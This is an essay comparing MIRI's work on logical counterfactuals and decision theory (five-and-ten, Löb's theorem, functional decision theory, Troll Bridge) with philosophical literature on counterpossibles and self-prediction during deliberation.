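An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show how a reasonable-looking program that reasons about itself can end up taking the five. Their example consists of one short program for the agent, A, and one for its universe, U:

```
A():  spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
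          "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
          where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
      if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
      otherwise return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

Each program can refer to the other's source code, and U pays out whatever the agent picks. If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the five, even though one would expect it to find no proof that the five is better and to return 10 by default.

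The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It shows that even a good system of proof can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. With □ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem reads □(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

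1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent eventually finds a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In standard logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning.
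6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The agent hasn't made a mistake in logic. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, because the agent doesn't take the ten. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent finds the proof through a long search.

The example is slightly contrived, as its inventors admit, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. A fairer test would use an agent that looks for any proof about what the two actions lead to, shortest first, and then takes the better action. This agent gets the $10 because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites U to do the same thing in a way that is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious ones hardly change in length,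 and the agent finds a spurious one first.

Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give an agent a definite but unreasonable expectation about an action it rarely takes. An agent that almost always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would do all sorts of harmful things, so it should turn left.

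Making the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, works better because its expectations then come from experience. But the results of a rare, unpredictable act can differ from those of a habit. For example, someone applying to be a security guard might get away with one random theft, but an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character won't hire an applicant who steals as a matter of policy.

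So the agent has to consider an action it may be able to prove it won't take. For a fixed program with fixed inputs, supposing a different output is like supposing that seven is not prime. This is why Demski and Garrabrant think most existing accounts of counterfactuals are no use to them, and they are largely right about the best-known ones. Conditional probability divides by the probability of the supposition, which gives 0/0 when the agent is certain it will do something else. The standard possible-worlds theories rely on the nearest possible world in which the program returns 10, but no such world exists.

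The causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl do better. In these models, arrows run from causes to effects, and evaluating an action means setting its value by hand and recalculating only what lies downstream. Given a diagram with a single node for the agent's choice of bill, this method solves the five-and-ten problem. But someone has to draw the diagram, and a description of the world detailed enough to include individual transistors doesn't identify which part of it is the agent's choice.

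### Philosophers on impossible suppositions

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and on David Lewis's account every counterpossible is true. If the five-and-ten agent is going to take the five, then "if it took the ten, it would get $10" is true, and so is "if it took the ten, it would get nothing". An agent that relied on such conditionals would have no basis for choosing. The spurious proof relies on much the same feature of logic, so reading Lewis would have given MIRI's researchers a clear description of their problem but not a solution.

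Daniel Nolan argued in 1997 that some counterpossibles, conditionals whose "if" part is impossible, are false. For example, Thomas Hobbes wrongly believed that he had squared the circle, which is impossible. If he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. That seems true, and "they would have cared" seems false. Nolan therefore added impossible worlds to Lewis's theory and kept most of the rest of it. On his account, a counterpossible is true if its "then" part holds in the nearest worlds, possible or not, where its "if" part holds.

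The result now depends on which impossible worlds are nearest. In one, the program returns 10 and U pays $10. In another, it returns 10 and U pays nothing, and in a third, arithmetic fails entirely. The agent needs the first to be the nearest. Nolan's theory allows for that, but it doesn't include a procedure a program could use to determine whether it is.

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek sorts the later work into families in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper for the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium. Similarity accounts develop Nolan's approach. Kocurek's examples include Barak Krakauer (2012), Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno (2013), and Boris Kment (2014). Another family extends causal models by adding nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. Such a model might have a node for the sum of 6288 and 1048, with arrows to two calculators computing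 it. Changing the node from 7336 to 7337 changes both displays. Kocurek's examples of this approach start with Jonathan Schaffer (2016) and Alastair Wilson (2018). By then MIRI had tried something very similar.

### MIRI's two attempts

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) tries to formalize updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's 2009 proposal in which every copy of an algorithm decides alike. Its test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Since the programs always do the same thing, each can only get 2 or 1, so a good theory should choose cooperation.

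Soares and Fallenstein's graphical version adds a node for the algorithm to a causal diagram, with arrows to both players' actions. To evaluate cooperation, the agent sets the algorithm's node to "cooperate", and both actions change together. The method works well given the diagram, but they could not say how to construct it.

One obstacle is finding the algorithm in the world. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscured code. The player might also copy the agent's action 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, in which case the diagram also needs a source of randomness. The other obstacle is working out what else would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. A program that refers to the algorithm directly would clearly be affected, but it's much less clear what would happen to a program that merely tends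 to agree with it, or to a rival who relies on a rough model of the agent.

The proof-based version uses no diagrams. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, through the available actions. It returns the first action that it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, leads to the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma it finds no proof that either action leads to 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to locate the copies, because any valid proof about the environment takes account of them. The procedure would need unlimited computing power to check whether each proof exists, a requirement that Soares and Fallenstein accepted in a definition.

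But the definition gives wrong answers. Suppose we use it to find the best action for a program that always returns Low, when High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. It's easy to prove that the program never returns Medium. Anything follows from a false supposition, so we can also prove that returning Medium leads to 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it picks Medium as the best action.

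The procedure avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. Suppose there were a proof that it never takes some action. The same reasoning would then prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome, and the procedure would take it, unless it had already found such a proof for another action. Taking it would contradict the original proof. As long as arithmetic is consistent, the procedure therefore gets the best outcome that it can prove any action achieves. The agent in the five-and-ten problem lacks this protection, because it doesn't take the ten when it finds a proof that doing so is worse.

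That success didn't satisfy Soares and Fallenstein. They wondered what it could mean to suppose that a program that always returns "Low" chose "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent. The procedure also needs definite proofs, so it can't handle environments that involve chance. It can also do worse than a less capable opponent. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins the number of dollars they wrote. A human who knows that the program can predict people writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would win nothing.

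### How MIRI used the philosophers' work

The three reference lists compared earlier contain nothing on counterpossibles, but two other MIRI papers cite work on them. The 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein cites a 1990 essay by Daniel Cohen only for the remark that counterpossibles are still very near the centre of philosophy, which helps to show that the problem matters. They add that, to their knowledge, no formal method suitable for decision theory exists, but they don't discuss any of the candidate methods.

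*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) cites six works, by Jonathan Bennett (1974), Lewis (1986), Cohen again, Brogaard and Salerno (2007), Jens Christian Bjerring (2013) and Sara Bernstein (2016). It lists them in one sentence as a sample of the research and does not include Nolan. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is missing, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. But they don't explain what any of the six works got wrong, and they set the question aside.

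One reason for this was that they considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They also pointed out that an agent only needs to know how other people's predictions would change if its own algorithm had a different output, which doesn't require a theory of every counterpossible.

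The point about conjectures is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician who asks what would follow if an open conjecture were false doesn't yet know whether it is true, whereas the five-and-ten agent can work out what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein had given a better example in 2015. People can imagine internet security failing because P = NP, which means roughly that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems they could still sensibly imagine this after someone had proved that P and NP differ. It would then be a genuine counterpossible, and people don't need a formal theory to find it plausible.

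### Two readings of "my decision algorithm"

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares put forward in 2017, is a successor to Dai's theory. According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a functional decision theorist picks whichever output of their decision algorithm has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm.

Kocurek writes the rival theories in a common form. Let V(a, s) be the value of taking action a when the world is in state s. P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent takes a, and P(s ‖ X) is the probability that s would obtain if X were the case. Each theory tells the agent to take the action with the highest total:

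```
Evidential:  sum over s of  P(s | a) × V(a, s)
Causal:      sum over s of  P(s ‖ the agent takes a) × V(a, s)
Functional:  sum over s of  P(s ‖ the agent's algorithm picks a) × V(a, s)
```

The supposition in the last line looks mathematically impossible for every action but one. Kocurek's main point is that whether it is impossible depends on what "the agent's algorithm" means. The phrase "if the number of planets were odd" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that there might have been seven or nine planets instead of eight, which is possible, or that the number eight might have been odd, which is not.

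The phrase "my decision algorithm" can be read in two ways. On the open reading, it means whatever algorithm I have, and I might have had a different one, as other agents do. On the fixed reading, it means this particular function, whose outputs could not have been different. Philosophers call these the *de dicto* and *de re* readings. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the fixed reading, which is why they need counterpossibles.

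Newcomb's problem shows how much the open reading can do. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Suppose first that the agent's algorithm, whatever it is, picks one box. The predictor would then have been studying a one-boxer, and the opaque box would very probably be full. If the algorithm picked both boxes, the opaque box would very probably be empty:

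- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares get the same figures on the fixed reading. The open reading doesn't require anything impossible, since there could easily be agents who take one box and others who take two. Causal decision theorists hold the contents of the opaque box constant, so for them taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

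In a causal diagram, the agent's disposition is an ordinary cause of both its action and the prediction. On the open reading, the agent imagines changing its disposition, while a causal decision theorist imagines changing only the action. Imagining a different disposition also gives the answer Yudkowsky and Soares want in the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A different disposition would not have removed the lesion, so the agent may as well smoke.

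Kocurek is a causal decision theorist and accepts the functional theory's verdicts only for the sake of argument, so he isn't defending a theory he holds. Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher who rejects the theory, had suggested something similar in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed. He asked why the agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary supposition that could be true. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to assume that an agent is certain it follows their theory and stays certain whatever it supposes. Schwarz guessed that there was a reason for this but couldn't find one in the paper.

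Kocurek turns that assumption into a condition called Counterfactual Robustness. If δ is the function that the agent actually runs, the condition is:

```
P(agent runs δ ‖ agent's algorithm picks a)  =  P(agent runs δ ‖ δ picks a)  =  1
```

In words, the agent is certain that it would still be running δ, whether it supposes that its algorithm picks a or that δ picks a. Given a few modest further assumptions, the open and fixed readings are then equivalent, and the agent has to reason about the impossible after all. Few people meet this condition, because few know their decision algorithm. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned it from years of therapy or a series of brain scans. The more important exception is an artificial agent that can read its own source code, the kind MIRI had in mind from the start.

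The condition also conflicts with the principle, in Nolan's 1997 paper, that any possible world, however strange, is closer to ours than any impossible one. By that principle, an agent supposing that its algorithm picks something else should imagine having a different algorithm before it imagines mathematics being different. A MIRI researcher who read Nolan for a theory of counterpossibles would have found a reason to think the agent might not need one.

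Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant close to the open reading, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor predicts the agent's actual function. They argued that to keep the prediction in line with the action, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating the actual function as if it behaved like the replacement, which brings back the impossible supposition. Their objection doesn't seem right for an ordinary predictor, which would have examined the replacement function if the agent had been running it.

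Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is stronger when there is no causal connection between the agents. They imagine two species that independently develop the same decision theory. If one had developed a different theory, the other would have carried on as before, so on the open reading neither species influences the other. On the fixed reading there is only one function, and changing its output changes what both species do. Kocurek argues that the open reading is enough for Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and a similar puzzle about fleeing from Death, but these examples don't include a causally unconnected twin. Anyone who wants agents to cooperate with causally unconnected copies of themselves still needs counterpossibles or a substitute for them.

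### Whether counterpossibles can be made to work

Schwarz doubted that the fixed reading could be made to work. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If an agent supposed in the same way that its function picks both boxes, it would conclude that the opaque box is empty, contains a million dollars and contains a round square. It is also unclear how much else should stay the same. If the function in fact gives one output in this problem and another in a different problem, the agent has to know whether to keep the second output while changing the first. Otherwise it may choose an act in this problem because of what a different act would achieve in the other one.

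Schwarz also worried about probability. An agent that supposes "A and not A" seems to have to give probability 1 to both A and not A, but the usual axioms require the two probabilities to add up to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a theorem supporting causal decision theory carries over to their own theory, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

Kocurek replies that "not" has two senses here, one used in the agent's own thinking and one used by the theorist in stating the axioms. An intuitionist logician, for example, does not accept that every statement is either true or false. Such a logician can be less than certain of "A or not A" in the intuitionist sense, while the theorist describing the logician's beliefs gives probability 1 to "A or not A" in the classical sense. Similarly, an agent can suppose a contradiction in its own terms while the theorist's probabilities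 still satisfy the axioms. This answers the charge that probabilities over impossible suppositions must be incoherent, but it doesn't settle which probabilities the agent should have.

Kocurek treats supposing the impossible as a shift in what one's words mean. To check a counterpossible, the agent considers combinations of a world and an interpretation of the agent's words that make the "if" part true, and checks whether they also make the "then" part true. People are fairly good at trying out other interpretations, which may explain how they can judge counterpossibles at all. But there are far too many combinations to consider, so the agent has to restrict itself to reasonable ones. Kocurek concedes that what counts as reasonable depends on the context and that the problem therefore "lingers".

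In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice depends on that restriction. One combination might reinterpret the output of the agent's function but leave the prediction unchanged, and an agent that uses it takes both boxes. Another might also change the prediction to match, and an agent that uses it takes one box. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which diagrams or similarity rankings work best in typical situations. That could work for choices that come up often, but it has the same problem as the security guard example if the agent has to learn about an action from the rare occasions when it took that action at random.

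A more recent critic, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, thinks there is nothing to learn. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that a predictor's model of an agent is rarely an exact copy. On this view, there is no fact about what a similar but different function would output in an impossible world where the agent's function had changed. The obvious repair is to ask what the agent would expect if it learned that its algorithm picks one box. But suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that its algorithm picks one box then gives the agent good evidence that it lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box, even though the choice has no effect on the gene or the prediction. Functional decision theorists want to take both boxes in that case.

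This is a serious objection to the fixed reading. It is much weaker against the open reading, in which the agent asks what would have been different, because having a different algorithm would not have given the agent different genes.

### What earlier reading would have saved

Nolan's similarity account had been in print for 17 years when MIRI published its 2014 agenda, but nothing suggests that MIRI's researchers used it. Nolan's paper addresses what makes a counterpossible true, whereas MIRI wanted a procedure for finding the best action. To turn the account into such a procedure, someone would have to rank the impossible worlds by similarity, and they would already need to know the answer to rank the world where U pays $10 as the nearest.

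Causal models with nodes for mathematical facts are a closer match, but Kocurek's earliest example appeared a year after MIRI's graphical attempt, so the researchers were not behind the philosophers on this point. Both groups also left open how to find the correct diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has been given one, and they describe working out such diagrams from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

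More contact with philosophers would most clearly have helped with the open reading. It required only a distinction that philosophers of language had used for decades, with no new theorem, and Schwarz raised the point in his blog post. If someone had raised it in 2014, MIRI could have offered its decision theory to human readers without first promising a theory of counterpossibles. That would have made the theory easier to defend, but it probably wouldn't have got the paper published, since the editors rejected it after Schwarz listed several other serious problems in his report.

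The researchers did not change course after Schwarz published the objection. Two years later, Levinstein and Soares still wrote in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that the theory needed a better account of counterpossibles. Others have since tried to do without one. One proposal, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, explicitly responds to Schwarz and to the philosopher William MacAskill, who had argued that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. MacAskill's example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leaves it off negative ones. Whether it is adding correctly depends on what the minus sign means there.

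Under the pragmatic proposal, the agent doesn't have to settle that open question about impossible worlds. It starts with the action that causal decision theory recommends, then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision process once their inputs and outputs are relabelled, as the two calculators match. It tests each apparent match, for example by inspecting code or running trials, and weights the possible gain by the probability that the match is real. If no match offers an improvement, it keeps the original action. According to the proposal, finding matches can be arbitrarily difficult in realistic settings.

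The agent that knows its own source code remains the hard case, though perhaps not for the reason Kocurek gives. People can suppose things they know to be false. A woman who knows she lives in Rome can still ask what her life would be like in Oslo. Similarly, an agent that has read its own code can ask what would have happened if it had been a different program. The agent in the five-and-ten problem could ask what U would pay a program that returns 10, and the answer is $10.

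It would then have to decide which different program to imagine. Many programs return 10, and some are badly broken in other ways, like the agent with the cosmic-ray damage. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* contains a version in which the agent pretends to forget facts about itself until several choices are consistent with what it still knows. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets that it is trying to get as much money as possible and compares all the ways of choosing between the bills. In general, though, the replacement program has to resemble the original in certain respects, which the proposal doesn't specify.

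The agent also needs to know where to put the replacement. This is easy in the five-and-ten problem, because U refers to A by name. A real agent would be a pattern of activity in some hardware, possibly with copies elsewhere in other programming languages. Demski and Garrabrant observe that once people can imagine swapping one agent for another, they have already divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, which is most of the problem. The 2015 graphical attempt got stuck at the same point, and none of the philosophical accounts that Kocurek surveys explains how to find the hole.

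## Testing the claim on predicting one's own choice

An agent that can read its own code may work out what it will do before it has finished choosing. Soares and Fallenstein saw this as a problem for evidential decision theory, which relies on conditional probabilities that are undefined for any action the agent is certain it won't take. Making the agent uncertain about its own behaviour keeps these probabilities defined, but Soares and Fallenstein found this unsatisfactory because it can produce misleading expectations, as in the cosmic-ray example.

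Philosophers had been arguing since the 1970s about whether people who are still making a choice should assign probabilities to their options at all.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between, and Isaac Levi later summed this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing doesn't give any of the options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi both defended, is that the agent gives them no probabilities at all.

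Spohn's simplest argument was that the probabilities people assign to their own choices play no role in deciding, because people choose the option they like best regardless of how likely they were to choose it.

There is also an argument from betting. Many philosophers measure how strongly people believe something by how much they would pay for a bet on it. Someone who would pay at most $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, applies this measure to a person's own options. Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, and someone offers a bet that pays $10 if the diner orders soup:

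1. The diner can order the soup and take the bet. If the bet costs $9, this brings a certain profit of $1. If it costs $10, the diner breaks even.
2. The diner should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 for a $10 prize. If betting measures belief, the diner is certain to order soup.
3. By the weak thesis, something the diner is certain not to do isn't a real option, so salad was never an option.
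4. The same reasoning removes every option that is worse than the best one, which leaves a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

Levi avoids this result by denying that the diner has probabilities for soup and salad while choosing between them.

Rabinowicz objects to the second step. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, the diner may be happy to order soup and take the bet, but wary of the bet alone. Levi replies that someone who is still choosing controls both the order and the bet, so no such doubt can arise. Rabinowicz grants that bets can't measure beliefs about a current choice, since offering a bet changes the reasons for choosing. But the chooser may still have such beliefs, even though betting can't measure them.

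The philosopher James Joyce went further in 2002 and argued that agents need beliefs about their own choices. In his model, a deliberating agent becomes more confident of deciding on an act as the act comes to look better. This isn't wishful thinking, because the belief helps to make itself true. Alan Hájek also rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). One of his objections is that agents who can't assign probabilities to their own choices also can't assign them to events that depend on those choices. If a man's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the thesis implies that he can't assign a probability to her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy.

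In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price answer that such gaps are ordinary. A detective who is still thinking through new evidence has no settled opinion about whether the butler is guilty, or about anything that depends on it. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), they argue that much of the dispute is about words, since Joyce counts as a belief what others would call an intention still being formed. That seems right about Joyce, who agrees with Levi on the point that matters most for choosing. Both hold that the probability of an act should not influence how good the agent thinks the act is.

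An agent can also do without that probability. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p", when p is something the person is deciding. Spohn's models make this formal:

```
Usual definition:  P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)
Spohn's models:    P_act(outcome), a separate probability function for each act
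```

The agent rates each act using that act's own function, so it never divides by the probability of the act. This avoids the problem Soares and Fallenstein described, where an act with probability zero leads to division by zero. The method was published 37 years before they wrote.

Spohn's notation removes only the problem of undefined probabilities, which Soares and Fallenstein considered less serious than the misleading ones. It doesn't tell an agent which probabilities to use. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) gets them from a causal diagram by deleting the arrows that lead into the agent's acts, much as Judea Pearl does, but someone still has to find the agent's act in the diagram.

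### Jeffrey's and Eells's repairs

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, tried to stop it from recommending acts merely because they would be good news. In 1983 he proposed that agents should choose only "ratifiable" acts. To test an act, the agent imagines having made a final decision to perform it, and then asks whether it still looks at least as good as the alternatives. The test makes sense because people occasionally decide on one thing and do another. In symbols, an act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b:

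```
V(a | the agent has decided on a)  ≥  V(b | the agent has decided on a)
```

In Newcomb's problem, with the same amounts as before and a predictor who forecasts the agent's decision with 99% accuracy, the expected winnings are:

| | Having decided on one box | Having decided on both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Without the ratifiability test, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because its expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. But an agent that has decided on one box would expect another $1,000 from taking both, so that decision isn't ratifiable. Only two-boxing passes the test, so the revised theory recommends it, as causal decision theory does.

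Sometimes no option passes the test. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city the traveller is reliably forecast to visit. Deciding on either Damascus or Aleppo gives the traveller reason to prefer the other, so neither choice is ratifiable.

Ellery Eells thought that evidential decision theory did not need an extra test if agents knew themselves well. As Spohn describes the argument, whatever the predictor has noticed about the agent can affect the agent's act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the prediction from its act. If it thinks the opaque box is full with probability p, it expects p × $1,000,000 from taking only that box and $1,000 more from taking both, whatever the value of p. The same argument applies to a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. For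 people who notice the desire, smoking is no further evidence that they have the gene.

Spohn accepts the argument about the gene but not its application to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may be responding to the decision itself. A long-standing commitment to taking one box causes both the prediction and the act. On this view, even a causal decision theorist should take one box, although Spohn had recommended taking both since 1976.

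### How much of this MIRI knew

Soares and Fallenstein knew about these repairs. They describe Jeffrey's and Eells's proposals in one sentence, as attempts to let an agent reconsider after learning what it would otherwise have done, and call them largely unsuccessful. When they discuss probability zero, they don't mention the thesis that deliberation excludes prediction.

Yet two works that MIRI's researchers cite for other reasons discuss it. Joyce's 2002 paper is a reply to Levi. Spohn's 2012 paper states the principle of "no probabilities for acts", quotes Levi's slogan, refers readers to Rabinowicz's criticisms and sets out the formal alternative. So the researchers had access to the older answer but apparently didn't connect it with their problem.

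The 2014 agenda cites Haim Gaifman's work on logic and probability, but his work on decisions may have been closer to the researchers' interests. In 1999 he analysed self-reference and circular reasoning in models of decisions. According to Liu and Price, he concluded that the standard theory should exclude probabilities for one's own acts because they involve unjustifiable circularities. The five-and-ten agent reasons in a circle of this general kind when it takes the five because of something it has proved about taking the five.

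### Whether Evidential Blackmail succeeds

Soares and Fallenstein answered Eells with the case of the trading program and the rumoured scandal, which they call Evidential Blackmail. The program learns from the researcher's demand for $100 million that either it will pay and there is no scandal, or it will refuse and there is one. An evidential reasoner pays, since it expects to lose $150 million otherwise.

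With only a 0.4% chance of a scandal, this is an expensive way to reason, as a comparison of the two policies shows:

- A program that pays receives the demand whenever there is no scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.
- A program that refuses receives the demand only when there is a scandal. Its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

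Soares and Fallenstein say that Eells's defence doesn't apply here, but they don't explain why. It doesn't apply because Eells dealt with cases where one thing, such as a gene, causes both the act and the bad outcome, and nothing causes both the payment and the scandal. They are unrelated until the demand arrives and connects them. The demand is like a lamp that lights up only when two coins land the same way up. Normally you can't infer how one coin landed from the other, but you can once you see the lamp lit.

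The case succeeds against Eells. Knowing its own beliefs and desires doesn't help the program, because given the demand, paying is still evidence of good news. Paying would stop being evidence only if the program knew itself well enough to know whether it will pay. But then one of its options would have probability zero, and it couldn't evaluate that option by the usual formula.

It is less successful against Jeffrey. Suppose the researcher's prediction depends on what the program decides, as one would expect of someone who reads source code. Once the demand has arrived, the program's losses in millions of dollars are:

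| | Having decided to pay (no scandal) | Having decided to refuse (scandal) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 250 |
| Refuse | 0 | 150 |

Refusing is better in both columns, so it is the only ratifiable act. But if the researcher can also foresee a last-second hardware fault that makes the program act against its decision, only paying is ratifiable, because paying is then a sure sign of no scandal even after the program has decided to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein call the researcher a perfect predictor without specifying whether that includes foreseeing such faults. Jeffrey's proposal deserved more than a sentence from them, although it would still fail in cases like Death in Damascus.

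Perfect prediction is a strong assumption. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that even an observer with full information can't always predict a free agent that doesn't choose at random. One example is an agent that hears the prediction and does the opposite. The blackmailer avoids this problem by stating an either-or that doesn't reveal the prediction.

### Taylor's and Demski's later accounts

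Two later proposals from researchers close to the agenda treat the consequences of actions the agent does not take as part of the agent's own point of view. Jessica Taylor, who had worked with Garrabrant and Soares on learning with delays, wrote *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. Demski followed with *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which was online by April 2021, more than forty years after Spohn's thesis.

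Taylor imagines a robot that takes action X, reads its source code and confirms that the code always outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. One of Taylor's alternatives is that taking Y would have meant having different code, which resembles the open reading of "my decision algorithm". Demski objected in the comments that if turning left has always paid $10, a world where the agent's code makes it turn right may be a strange one, where turning right happens to pay $100. The agent might then turn right for no good reason. Taylor thought it even stranger to imagine that a perfect maximiser had chosen the worse option, but later became somewhat less confident in the different-code alternative.

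The other alternative is "counterfactual nonrealism", on which there is no fact about what would have happened. An agent has several possible actions only because it doesn't yet know which one it will take. Levi held much the same view of options, since he counted an act as available only while the agent's beliefs left it open. He and Taylor both face the awkward consequence that what an agent could do depends on who is considering the question. The agent may have two options while an observer with a faster computer sees only one.

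A philosopher can say that an agent certain of its act is no longer choosing, but a program still has to return something. Researchers in Taylor's circle therefore used the "chicken rule": if an agent proves that it will take some action, it immediately does something else. An agent with consistent logic will then never find such a proof. The rule amounts to the weak thesis in code, and it prevents the false proof in the five-and-ten problem.

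It doesn't help with the Troll Bridge problem. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason such as an inconsistency in its logic. The agent reasons that if it could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only if its reasoning had broken down. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so the proof would be correct. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, and it stays put even though it could have crossed safely.

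Demski responds by treating beliefs about what would happen as basic, as Ramsey did with degrees of belief. The theory then only has to specify which combinations of these beliefs are coherent, without identifying the one correct counterfactual. A minimal rule is that if an agent believes B would lead to A, and B happens, then A must happen too. In Troll Bridge, the agent can keep expecting 10 from crossing even while it imagines having a proof that crossing yields −10. It would then cross for a good reason, and the argument for not crossing fails.

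Demski wants some limits on these beliefs. He argues that if an agent's expectations about what an act would bring differ from its expectations given that it takes the act, someone can sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose money. He concludes that the two should agree in real situations and differ only in imagined ones like the one above. Spohn and Levi's work suggests the objection that a bet that depends on the agent's own act also gives the agent a reason to perform or avoid that act, so it isn't obvious that such bets reveal a fault in the agent's beliefs. Anyone using Demski's argument would benefit from reading Rabinowicz first.

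Demski did take one idea from philosophy. In the discussion of Taylor's post, he credits Hájek with the idea that conditional probability is basic and not defined by division. Most philosophers who accept this still use the division formula whenever the probability of the condition isn't zero. Demski has to depart further from the formula, because even a proof that crossing leads to −10 must not force the agent to expect −10 from crossing.

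Demski also asks how an agent could learn such beliefs from experience, a question Spohn and Levi didn't raise. In his example, the small box in Newcomb's problem holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that one. An agent takes the big box alone as an experiment and gets $10. If it believes that its act can't affect the contents, it concludes that taking both would have brought $11. Agents that take both boxes don't get $11, but nothing this agent sees will ever correct its conclusion. Demski suggests refunding bets about an act when the agent doesn't take it, so that a rival hypothesis doesn't lose money on them.

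Ordinary refundable bets still fail in Troll Bridge, because a proof about crossing fixes their price. Demski wanted a kind of bet that such proofs wouldn't affect, but wrote that he had not yet constructed one. He also left this either-or kind of blackmail to a different theory, in which agents choose their policies before they see the evidence. This is reasonable, because an evidential reasoner who could choose a policy before the demand arrived would choose to refuse.

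## Testing the claim on reasoners with limited computing power

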